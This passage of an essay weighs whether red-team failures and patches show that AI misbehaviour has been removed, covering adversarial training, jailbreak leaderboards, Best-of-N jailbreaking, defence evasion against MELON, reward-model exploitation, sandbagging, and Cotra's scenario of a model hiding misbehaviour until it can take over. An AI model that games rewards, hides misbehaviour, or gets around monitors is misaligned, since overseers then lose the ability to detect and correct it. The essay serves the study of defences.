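Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, used the same artificial task to show that resistance to one attack can rule out resistance to another. They added an attacker who can change a few features a lot, as long as the changes total no more than 2. This attacker can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 but hardly affects the weak features, whose sum in the example above is about 300. The original attacker can change that sum by 600 but cannot flip the strong feature. One of the two attackers can therefore defeat a classifier whichever features it relies on. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, can be below 50%, the rate a classifier gets by always giving the same answer.

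The conflict was milder on real photographs. A CIFAR-10 network trained against small changes to every pixel was 71.0% accurate under that attack. When the attacker could choose, for each image, between that attack and one that limits the total change, accuracy fell to 16.4%. Training on both attacks raised it to 61.1%. Without any conflict it could have reached 66.2%, the score of a network trained and tested on the second attack alone, so combining the defences lowered accuracy by about five points. An undefended network scored 0% against both attacks, so the original patch had failed to stop the second attack but had not made it more effective.

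Training against three kinds of attack gave only about 50% robust accuracy on handwritten digits, partly because of a new case of obfuscated gradients. The network learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which blocks small changes but also hides the gradients that the other two training attacks needed. Those attacks then failed in training, and the network seemed robust until Tramèr and Boneh tried attacks that don't use gradients. PGD training had not caused this problem when Mądry and colleagues used it against a single kind of change.

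Attackers can also mix methods. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against both pixel changes and rotations. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to pick one, and 56.0% when the attacker combined weaker versions of both.

Adversarial training can more directly harm performance on image changes that involve no attacker. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tested CIFAR-10 networks on 15 kinds of image damage. The last column of the table shows AutoAugment, which trains a network on a mixture of image transformations. Yin and colleagues removed brightness and contrast changes from the mixture because the test included them.

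| Damage to the photograph | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 87% | 97% |
| Speckle noise | 70% | 82% | 81% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 83% | 78% |
| Fog | 90% | 73% | 95% |
| Changed contrast | 82% | 77% | 95% |
| Average of all 15 kinds | 77% | 81% | 86% |

Adversarial training improved the average, so the average alone doesn't show the 17-point loss on fog. The loss on contrast is smaller than the nine-point loss on undamaged photographs, so it may only reflect the network's lower accuracy in general. But lower accuracy in general can't explain the results for the most severe contrast change, where accuracy fell from 85.66% to 55.29%, according to earlier work by Ford and colleagues that Yin and colleagues cite.

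Yin and colleagues explain this result by the spatial scale of the corruption. Noise changes sharply from pixel to pixel, while fog changes brightness gradually across the whole picture. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns, which fog disturbs. When the researchers added noise that varied only gradually, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

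Yin and colleagues tried to make a network more robust to fog by training it on random noise with the same mixture of fine and broad variation, but this made it perform worse in fog. In the heaviest fog, its accuracy was 46%, compared with 74% for an ordinary network. A network trained with AutoAugment instead of fog-like noise did far better, though they did not show that AutoAugment protects against deliberate attacks.

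### Networks that ignore meaningful changes

Adversarial training assumes that no allowed change alters the correct answer. If the limit on changes is too generous, the training teaches a network to ignore changes that matter. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) by reversing the usual attack. They altered handwritten digits until people read a different digit, then checked whether the network still gave the old answer.

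The researchers' automated method takes a digit, finds the most similar image of a different digit after small rotations and shifts, and moves the original towards it within a limit on how much each pixel can change. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, the automated method succeeded on 37% of digits and the manual one on 88%.

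One network was mathematically proven to keep the original, correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any attack with changes of up to 0.4. The proof was valid, but the network kept original labels even after changes had made them wrong. Its labels matched people's on 63% of the automated examples and only 12% of the manual ones. Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network trained with PGD at a limit of 0.3. On a small set of digits that people read differently after changes of that size, its labels never matched people's, while an undefended network's matched on 33%. Networks did worse on this test when they were trained to withstand larger changes.

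The ordinary test set does not reveal the problem because its digits are tidy and centred, with few borderline cases. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the problem by also rotating and shifting digits during training, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network. A better measure of distance would help in principle, but they showed that constructing one that always matches human judgement is as hard as the classification task itself.

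Tramèr and colleagues' experiments cover only handwritten digits, but they weaken Yang and colleagues' argument about separate categories. Images of different digits in the collection are at least 0.737 apart, yet Tramèr and colleagues made digits that people read differently by changing each pixel by at most 0.3. The gap between images in a collection therefore overstates how far an image is from the nearest one that people would label differently. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such close images may exist but expect them to be rare in a test set.

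### Dangerous requests and harmless ones

Suppose a chatbot with a classifier safeguard receives 1,000,000 harmless requests and 100 dangerous ones in a day. The table shows what the safeguard might block at different thresholds. All the numbers are invented:

| Threshold | Dangerous requests blocked | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 500 (0.05%) |
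| 0.7 | 90 | 10 | 5,000 (0.5%) |
| 0.5 | 97 | 3 | 40,000 (4%) |
| 0.3 | 99 | 1 | 200,000 (20%) |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 stops 20 more dangerous requests and blocks 4,500 more harmless ones, or 225 for each extra catch. The next step costs 5,000 harmless requests per catch, and the last one 80,000. Because dangerous requests are so rare, over 98% of blocked requests are harmless even at 0.7. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as

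harm from one missed request ÷ harm from one needless refusal > extra harmless requests blocked ÷ extra dangerous requests blocked

A developer worried about weapons that could kill thousands may reasonably accept a ratio that would be absurd for a filter against rude language.

Moving a classifier's threshold always trades missed attacks against refusals of harmless requests, but a better classifier can reduce both. Anthropic's prototype refused almost half of ordinary traffic, while its 2026 system refused only 0.05%, and red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for either. A hurried patch may not reduce both errors. For example, Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 flagged more harmless coding requests.

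A low overall refusal rate can still be a serious problem for some users. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a harmless question close to a forbidden topic, such as a chemistry student's question about toxic compounds. If every refusal fell on those conversations, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean the filter refused half of them. Tests on borderline questions are therefore more informative. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's test, the mildest patch that stopped every rephrased request also made GPT-3.5 Turbo refuse 22% of harmless questions on similar topics.

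### Possible trade-offs in correcting misbehaviour

None of these experiments trained away a misaligned tendency, so we can only infer how their results apply to one. Suppose developers find that a chatbot flatters users by agreeing with their mistakes, and they train it on conversations in which the right reply is to disagree. The chatbot might learn to contradict confident users even when they are right. It would then resemble the digit networks that kept giving the same answer after the correct answer had changed. Developers could guard against this by adding conversations in which the user is right and testing the chatbot on both kinds.

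The chatbot might instead stop agreeing openly but leave out facts that the user would dislike. If raters still reward replies that please people, penalising open agreement could make omission more common, much as training against small pixel changes made networks worse in fog. Or omission might have been just as common before the training, and developers might notice it only once the open flattery is gone. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 results fit that milder possibility, since their patch did not make the other attack more effective. Developers can tell which happened only if they measure omission both before and after the training.

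Whether such a trade-off is avoidable depends partly on whether the chatbot can distinguish cases that need different answers. The conflict that Tsipras and colleagues proved arises because some inputs look identical but need opposite answers. Similarly, if a chatbot cannot distinguish users who are right from users who are wrong, training it to disagree more often will also make it contradict more users who are right. Training may still cause these errors in a chatbot that can distinguish the two groups, but the task does not make them unavoidable.

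## What a red team's failure to find exploits shows

Developers usually check a patch by having people or programs try to break the patched model. Finding nothing is some evidence that the patch works, but it is reassuring only if the attackers would probably have found an exploit had there been one. Testers spent thousands of hours before Fable 5's launch without finding a universal jailbreak, and Amazon's researchers reported a narrower bypass two days after the launch.

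### How far silence should move a belief

Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that a model has an exploit of a certain kind, and a red team then looks for one and finds nothing. Let d be the team's detection power, the probability that it would find an exploit if one existed. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an exploit exists is now

P₀(1 − d) ÷ [ P₀(1 − d) + (1 − P₀) ]

where P₀ is the probability before the search. The formula assumes that the team never reports an exploit that isn't real.

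If the prior probability that an exploit exists is 90% and the team's detection power is 69%, the chance that an exploit exists and the team missed it is 0.9 × 0.31, or 0.279. The chance that there was nothing to find is 0.1. The probability that an exploit exists, given that the team found none, is therefore 0.279 ÷ 0.379, or about 74%. With a detection power of 95%, it falls to about 31%.

| Detection power | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% | Starting from 99% |
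|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 82% | 98% |
| 69% | 24% | 74% | 97% |
| 95% | 5% | 31% | 83% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% | 50% |

The 69% figure comes from a comparison by Nasr and colleagues. On a selected subset of their scenarios and defences, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and human attackers collectively succeeded every time. The figure is only illustrative here, because a success rate over a set of scenarios differs from the chance that a search will find at least one exploit in a new system, which is much harder to measure.

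A second team helps if it searches differently. Two independent teams with 69% power each would both miss an exploit about 10% of the time, and if neither found one, the probability that an exploit exists would fall from 90% to 46%. If the second team only repeated the first team's attacks, it would miss the same exploits, and the probability would stay near 74%.

For chatbots, the starting probability that an exploit exists should probably be high. OpenAI concedes in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports a 100% success rate in jailbreaking the systems tested, although the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

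If an exploit almost certainly exists, it is more useful to ask whether an attacker with a given budget could find it than whether it exists. A red team's failure to find an exploit in 1,000 hours is good evidence that an equally skilled attacker would fail in 10 hours, but much weaker evidence that one would fail in 100,000.

### Random tests and the rule of three

When tests are random, statisticians can say something more exact. If a model fails each test with probability p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

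p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a developer who runs 3,000 tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Even a 0.1% failure rate may be too high, since a chatbot with a million similar conversations a day could fail 1,000 times a day.

The rule holds only if the tests are random draws from the conditions the developer cares about, and attackers don't choose their prompts at random. Suppose one prompt in a million works as a jailbreak. A sample of 3,000 random prompts would almost certainly contain no jailbreaks, but an attacker may be able to see which attempts come close, for example because the chatbot answers part of the request. The attacker might then succeed within a few hundred tries by keeping the best attempts and varying them. The developer's bound of 0.1% would be correct, but it would be almost useless for estimating how long this attacker needs.

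### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some researchers have tried to get more out of a small test than a count of failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, wanted to predict what a model would do over far more prompts than a developer can test. Their method works roughly like this:

1. Take a sample of prompts and estimate, for each one, the probability that the model will respond with a specified harmful behaviour. For a particular harmful text, the model's own token probabilities give the answer, even if it is one in a billion.
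2. Pick out the prompts with the highest probabilities.
3. Fit a curve to show how the highest probability grows as the number of prompts increases.
4. Extend the curve to the number of prompts expected in real use.

They could forecast several kinds of harmful behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) found a similar regularity in repeated attacks. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, a program makes random superficial changes to a harmful request and keeps submitting new versions until one works. With up to 10,000 versions of each request, it succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The success rate after N attempts roughly followed

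−log(success rate) = a · N^(−b)

where a and b are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of requests after 100 attempts and on 30% after 1,000. The curve then predicts 53% after 10,000 attempts and 72% after 100,000. A developer who stopped at 100 attempts and reported 10% would give a badly misleading picture of what a patient attacker could do.

The repeated-attack curve can't be fitted when every attempt has failed. Jones and colleagues' method can work without any successes, but it may require the model's internal probabilities, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Both methods also assume that later attempts resemble earlier ones, so the old curve no longer applies if an attacker invents a new technique.

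### People and programs as attackers

Whether people or programs make better attackers depends on the system. Nasr and colleagues point out that simple gradient-based programs attack image classifiers far better than any person could by hand. A person often has to adapt the program to the defence, however. In Go, a trained adversary exploited KataGo's weakness to rings before any person is known to have done so.

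In 2025, people were still better than automated search at attacking chatbots. Entrants in Nasr and colleagues' competition produced 265 successful attacks on the defence that marks trusted text and 178 on the one that repeats the user's request, with only limited information about the defences and limited feedback from them. The more than 500 entrants had a combined success rate of 100%, but that doesn't mean that any single entrant would have beaten the automated search.

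Automated attacks have improved since the 2025 comparison, so it may already understate what programs can do. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that it says generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. People and programs miss different exploits, which is a good reason to use both.

### The FAR.AI leaderboard

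*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of FAR.AI's comparison of leading models. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, which can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They tried 1,000 random combinations, plus 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together by hand.

The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Testing every attack on every request would have been impractical, so the team worked in stages. In each domain, they first tried an attack on eight requests. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on the domain's full set of 72. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set.

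| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The team found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini. Many are variations on the same ideas, so there are fewer separate weaknesses than jailbreaks. The team also found none in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models.

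The Gemini results show how much a red team's chance of finding an exploit depends on the attacker. Only 1.8% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 46% of the expert ones. A tester who tried 20 of the random attacks would have had about a 70% chance of finding no universal jailbreak. With 20 of the expert attacks, the tester would almost certainly have found one.

However, the expert attacks were not a fully independent check. In Grok and Gemini, they did best in the domains where the random attacks did best, with a correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the red-teamer had improved attacks on the same weak points rather than found new kinds of weakness. If both searches miss the same weaknesses, finding no exploits with either is only slightly better evidence that none exist than finding none with one.

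The failure to find universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 and Sol is good evidence that stock attacks no longer work, but much weaker evidence about other attacks. By the rule of three, 1,000 failed random attacks imply that fewer than about 0.3% of attacks drawn in the same way are universal. Up to 300,000 attacks in a pool of 100 million could therefore still be universal.

The $14,200 minimum uses the same rule, so it applies to an attacker who tries combinations from FAR.AI's pool at random. The figure is the same for every model and domain where the search found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini. It therefore cannot show whether Fable or Sol is stronger, or how far either is above the minimum. FAR.AI warns in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that the result is "not a certificate of safety".

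Grading errors could also have hidden some jailbreaks. Team members checked 600 replies and found that the automatic grader had missed 23.6% of the successful attacks. If it missed successes at that rate throughout, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69% and would not count as universal. All the successes in this check came from Gemini and an earlier version of Grok, so the grader's miss rate on Fable and Sol is unknown.

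A more serious limit is that Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, such as AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking. These attacks need a new search against each model, which would have been too expensive across the whole test. But Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The test was therefore probably least able to detect exploits in the two models where it found none.

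The leaderboard also contains a small example of a patch. The expert attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. The developers had evidently strengthened the biology safeguards, but in the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more.

### What the UK institute found in GPT-5.6

By contrast, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in each of several rounds of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, according to OpenAI. Some worked during long tasks in which the model looked for vulnerabilities and developed exploits. AISI often developed a jailbreak within hours, and the jailbreaks did not appear to lower the model's performance on public tests of hacking ability.

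OpenAI changed the safeguards after each round. By launch it had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. This account comes from OpenAI, which had little reason to exaggerate the problem. AISI's list of red-team publications, which runs to late November 2026, includes no separate report on these tests.

FAR.AI began testing Sol within days of the launch, but under quite different conditions:

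| | AISI | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Several rounds up to the launch on July 9, 2026 | The week of July 13, 2026 |
| Domains | Universal jailbreaks reported for cyberattacks | Cyberattacks and four kinds of weapon |
| Access | The safety monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and live classifier results | The model's replies through the ordinary developer interface |
| Attacks | New jailbreaks in each round, after OpenAI's changes | 1,500 attacks fixed in advance |
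| Tasks | Included long tasks with many steps | One message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up |
| Result | Universal jailbreaks in every round | None |

The two results are compatible. FAR.AI tested a later version of the safeguards than AISI did, with much weaker attacks and much less information, so its result doesn't show that OpenAI's last changes stopped the kind of attack AISI was using. AISI's result also doesn't show that a criminal could break Sol within hours, because a criminal would not see the monitor's reasoning or the classifier results. A skilled attacker with ordinary access and several weeks to work would get results somewhere between those of the two tests.

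GPT-5.5 had a similar history. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks in six hours and could not verify OpenAI's final fix. FAR.AI later tested the same model and found no universal jailbreak.

OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks and tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the attack did not make the model less capable. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI changed the safeguards.

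That 0% is for an attack OpenAI already knew about. AISI's success within hours suggests that informed people could still find exploits quickly after hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours. AISI may have succeeded because of its skill or its access, and the published results do not separate the two.

### Making a clean result informative

A red team that finds no exploits should at least report its budget, including people, hours, queries and computing, and whether its attacks were still improving when the search ended. The GPT-5.6 tests show that a large budget is not enough by itself.

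The attackers should also know how the defence works. Nasr and colleagues tested MELON, a defence against prompt injection, with and without this knowledge. MELON runs a chatbot a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the chatbot takes the same action both times, MELON attributes the action to an attacker's instruction. An automated search with no information about the defence succeeded 76% of the time. When given full details, the search produced instructions that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

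A test that gives the red team full information about the system is a safer basis for a claim of security, though some developers might object that real attackers won't have that information. Attackers can often work out a good deal from a system's behaviour, and details leak. A second test with ordinary access can show how much secrecy adds to security.

A red team's detection power is hard to know, but developers can estimate it with planted flaws. One team deliberately adds flaws to a model, and another searches for them without knowing where they are. If the searchers find 14 of 20, their estimated power is 70%. With so few flaws, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 46% to 88%. If the same team then finds nothing in a real model, a 90% starting probability that the model is flawed falls to between 52% and 83%.

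AISI has used a related exercise, an auditing game, to evaluate ten methods for detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. The main problem with planted flaws is that they may be easier to find than natural ones. A red team that finds every flaw its colleagues thought to plant may still miss one that nobody thought of. The estimate may also be too high if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

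With small image classifiers, researchers can sometimes calculate exactly which failures exist and see how many an attack missed. Wong and colleagues did this for a small digit classifier, far simpler than any chatbot, and showed that the PGD attack had found about 71% of the failures.

### Guarantees and their limits

For some classifiers, a mathematical guarantee can replace the search. A widely used method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It works as follows:

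1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each.
2. Have an ordinary classifier label every copy.
3. Output the most common label.

If the classifier gives the most common label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than half, then no change to the image smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the output. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, R is a straight-line distance, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, as in Ford and colleagues' formula for the nearest error. The guarantee covers every attack within that distance, including ones that nobody has invented, because a small change to the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies.

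Nobody can check all possible copies, so developers estimate p from a sample. The rule of three works here because the defender chooses the noise, and the attacker cannot influence which copies the sample includes. If σ is 0.25 and all 1,000 noisy copies in a sample receive the same label, then p is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, and R is about 0.69. If all 100,000 copies in a larger sample receive the same label, R is about 1.0, so 100 times as much computing extends the guaranteed distance by less than half.

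These distances are short: under the usual CIFAR-10 limit, an attacker can move an image by about 1.74, well outside both guarantees. The developers could use more noise, but the classifier would then make more mistakes on the noisy copies. A rotated photograph may also lie far outside the guaranteed distance. The guarantee is only that the label will stay the same, which doesn't help if the label was wrong to begin with or if the change actually turns one digit into another.

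*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives results for DensePure, a leading 2022 method that removes noise from images before classifying them. On ImageNet, it had a certified accuracy of 77.8%, meaning that it labelled 77.8% of images correctly with a guarantee that no change within a set distance would alter the label. Certified accuracy fell to 54.6% when the guarantee had to cover three times that distance. DensePure was 84% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary classifier.

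Guarantees of this kind are hard to extend to chatbots. Smoothing can protect a text classifier against an attacker who can change only a few words or characters. But a chatbot user can write an entirely new message, and can make the same dangerous request in almost entirely different words. A guarantee that covered only small edits to known jailbreaks would not cover most of what an attacker can try.

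## The argument from this record to patching misalignment

Several researchers have used the history of patched classifiers, Go programs and chatbots as a warning about misalignment. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Patches usually stopped the failures that developers had trained on, but new searches found other failures of the same kind.
2. Developers will mostly correct misalignment in the same way, by training a model on misbehaviour they have already seen.
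3. The reasons why those patches fell short also apply to training against misbehaviour.
4. So some misaligned tendencies that nobody has seen will probably remain after the training.

This is an argument from precedent, so the conclusion could be false even if every premise is true. The claim about past patches has the most evidence, though a few patches did hold. The claim about developers is a forecast. It fits how they handle jailbreaks, but they have other tools, such as removing dangerous material from the text a model first learns from. OpenAI did this for its gpt-oss models, but Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and worked on the Go experiments, thinks the practice hasn't spread because nobody wants to interfere with the most expensive stage of training (*Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, 2026). The claim about shared causes is the weakest, because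 an unwanted aim may not behave like a vulnerable input.

A shorter version of the argument is that once developers have fixed every problem they can see, only problems they can't see are left. That is true by definition, but there may be none.

### Three conclusions of different strength

The most modest conclusion is that a model's good behaviour on patched cases doesn't guarantee good behaviour on others. The record is almost enough to establish this, since it takes only one clear counterexample. KataGo's retrained network of May 2023 beat the original ring adversary, then lost 47% of its games to a retrained adversary. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) makes the same point about chatbots, where stopping particular jailbreaks doesn't guarantee that no others remain.

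A stronger conclusion is that some misaligned behaviour will remain and show up in use. This requires both the premise about shared causes and a reason to expect that something will trigger the behaviour. Carlini told alignment researchers in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that he studies attackers partly because they give an estimate of the worst case. If a determined attacker can't make a model deceive its user, it won't happen by chance either. But an attacker's success doesn't show that the behaviour will occur in ordinary use, because the attack may depend on an input that no ordinary user would type.

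Even rare harmful behaviour can appear when a model is used heavily. In a post quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi in *AI #168* (2026), the researcher Santiago Aranguri warns that a harmful behaviour that occurs once in a million runs will rarely appear in testing but will inevitably appear after release.

The argument's strongest conclusion is that the misaligned behaviour left after patching could be catastrophic. This would require the behaviour to be dangerous, the model to have the ability and opportunity to do great damage, and people to fail to stop it in time. The record contains little evidence on any of these conditions, because its failures are mostly mislabelled pictures, lost games and answers that models were supposed to refuse to give.

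Gleave and colleagues concede much of this in their 2023 FAR.AI essay, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. They imagine a self-driving car that earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 10 for crashing. Because of a flaw in the scoring, it also earns 3 points for circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs. Anyone with the stickers can waste the passengers' time, but the flaw doesn't give the car an incentive to crash. Developers might tolerate many flaws like this if they could rule out the few that kill people.

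However, a minor failing can become serious as a model gains abilities. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Gleave sees this as an old behaviour in a more capable model. He notes that models once cheated by editing the tests of their own code, and can now find an unknown flaw in widely used software and break into another company. The incident doesn't show that a misaligned tendency survived a patch. OpenAI had removed the model's safeguards against hacking for the test, and Gleave thinks its training may well have encouraged the behaviour.

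### The overseer as the vulnerable model

Gleave and colleagues' main argument partly avoids the question of whether aims resemble inputs. People can't rate every reply a chatbot writes in training, so developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict their ratings. Gleave and colleagues worry about attacks on this second network:

1. The reward model scores the chatbot's replies.
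2. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely.
3. Training is therefore a search for replies that the reward model overrates, much as an attacker searches for images that a classifier mislabels.
4. If the reward model is as easy to fool as other networks, the search will find such replies.
5. The chatbot learns to fool the reward model instead of doing what its developers wanted.

A chatbot can exploit its reward model during training without any outside attacker. Gleave and colleagues point out that existing reward models give high scores to some gibberish, and that developers have to penalise a chatbot for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. People can correct the reward model during training, but only if they notice the exploit in time and aren't fooled by it themselves.

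A test that developers run only after training is safer, because the model gets no reward for passing it. But a company that has spent a lot of money on a model is unlikely to scrap it over one failed test, and will probably adjust the training and test again. Suppose a test misses 10% of misaligned models, and each adjustment produces a new model that is still misaligned. If the results are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten such models will pass.

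Gleave and colleagues rated the risk as high for methods that train a model on an overseer's scores, and low to medium for training a model to imitate people and for tools used only to inspect a model. So their argument counts against some ways of correcting a model much more than others.

They also estimated an 80% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the world, would arrive before researchers solved adversarial robustness. This combined a 45% chance that a solution would come later and a 35% chance that it never would. Their standard for "solved" was low, requiring only that attackers could not, in practice, exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. A flaw that let someone permanently trick a system into giving up 10% more in a trade would be acceptable. These are subjective judgements from March 2023, and Gleave has since changed his mind about part of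 the problem.

### Patches that teach a model not to be caught

Ajeya Cotra reached a more alarming conclusion without relying on adversarial examples. In *Without specific countermeasures* (Cold Takes, 2022), she imagines a company that trains a very capable model on human feedback across many kinds of task. When the company catches the model doing something egregious, such as bypassing security, it penalises that behaviour, looks for similar past incidents, and uses adversarial training on situations that might provoke more.

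Cotra expects this to greatly reduce the misbehaviour that the company can detect. But the model then earns the most reward by avoiding anything that people could later discover and punish, until it can take control of the rewards itself. The company can't penalise a takeover that succeeds. In Cold Takes' *Appendices* to the essay, she expects an eventual takeover even if developers test for unintended behaviour and train it away. She thinks a takeover is avoidable, but only with a different training strategy.

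Cotra's argument and the one from adversarial robustness reach similar conclusions for nearly opposite reasons. KataGo kept losing to rings because it learned too little from the examples, whereas Cotra's model learns very well to avoid punishment. Better generalisation might fix KataGo's weakness, but it would make the problem Cotra describes worse. The Go results therefore lend her argument little direct support, and a chatbot that resisted every jailbreak wouldn't refute it.

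Cotra also points out that a long run of successful patches could leave both sides of the debate unmoved. As an invented example, suppose there is a 95% chance that tests would stop finding misbehaviour if patches had removed the unwanted aim, and a 90% chance if the model had only learned to hide it. After clean tests, someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would put the chance that the patches had removed the aim at only about 51%.

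### A prediction about chatbots

In July 2024, Gleave made a forecast from the Go results that we can now check. He told *Scientific American*, for its article *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, that if researchers couldn't solve the problem in a domain as simple as Go, there seemed little near-term prospect of patching similar problems such as jailbreaks in ChatGPT. In the same article, Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, called the Go results some of the strongest evidence yet that it is hard to make advanced models "robustly behave as desired".

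Two years later, the forecast looks half right. Testers still find universal jailbreaks in the best-defended chatbots, including the one for GPT-5.6 Sol that AI Frontiers mentions. But this has become much harder, and Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that his team needs weeks to find one in such models. He spent most of his decade in the field doubting that anyone would solve adversarial robustness, but he now thinks defenders have the advantage when an attacker wants detailed harmful help over a long conversation. An attack on an image classifier only has to change one label, whereas this attacker needs the chatbot to interpret the request correctly and keep helping for thousands of tokens without the model or a separate monitor detecting a problem.

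Part of the mistake in 2024 was probably to assume that a game with simple rules would be easier to defend than a chatbot. A Go program has to answer every legal move and can't ban its opponent, whereas chatbot developers can have the model refuse requests, ban users, and add filters outside the model. An inference from jailbreaks to misalignment could go wrong in the same way, because the available defences may differ.

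Gleave's reasons for optimism apply to some misaligned behaviour. He says that even a jailbroken model usually states what it is about to do in its written reasoning, which gives a monitor a good chance of catching it. A monitor would have similar chances to catch a misaligned model during a project with many steps, if the model still described its plans as openly, but fewer chances to catch a single, subtle act of sabotage.

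The improvement also didn't come automatically with smarter models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that models' capability scores correlate only weakly with their resistance to jailbreaks, accounting for less than 10% of the variation (R² = 0.097). He credits deliberate investment for the improvement, and adds that attacks have become more sophisticated as defences have improved.

### How much the precedents count

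Image classifiers, Go programs and chatbots all use neural networks trained by similar methods, so one underlying weakness could explain much of the record. The three cases are therefore weaker evidence than three independent precedents would be. But the shared methods also make them more relevant to misalignment, because developers would probably use the same methods on a misaligned model.

Some of the same people also appear throughout this record. Carlini helped re-test defences for both images and chatbots, and Gleave worked on the Go research and now leads the organisation behind the AI Security Leaderboard. This overlap matters more for which systems researchers attack and what they count as a success than for whether an attack worked, which others can often check by running it again.

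Publication also biases the record, because breaking a defence usually makes a better paper than failing to break one. The best remedy is to study every eligible defence, as Athalye and colleagues did in their review. In his talk, Carlini answers the criticism that anyone can find weak papers to attack by pointing to the plateau among the best CIFAR-10 defences. Secrecy can bias the record in the opposite direction, since criminals and companies don't have to publish the exploits they find.

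Gleave and colleagues claim in FAR.AI's essay that every defence has either been broken or not yet faced a concerted attack. This is hard to disprove, because they could put any surviving defence in the second group. Mądry and colleagues' image classifier is close to a counterexample. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the best defences largely stop attacks that rely on changes too small to see.

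The choice of precedent affects what people expect from the next patch as much as the count does. Cotra acknowledges that the unintended behaviour seen so far has been mostly harmless, and that developers have easily corrected most of it with human feedback or adversarial training. Someone who reasons from those corrections will expect the next one to work too, rather than to leave gaps as the record in adversarial robustness would suggest.

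Which precedent fits better depends largely on whether anything will search for the gaps. If nothing does, a misaligned tendency that appears only in very strange situations may never matter. If a user, the training process or the model itself searches for such situations, the adversarial robustness record is the better guide. In a talk excerpted by Willison (September 2024), Carlini advised alignment researchers to choose problems that don't require solving adversarial examples first, and said they would lose otherwise. He didn't claim that every alignment problem requires solving them.

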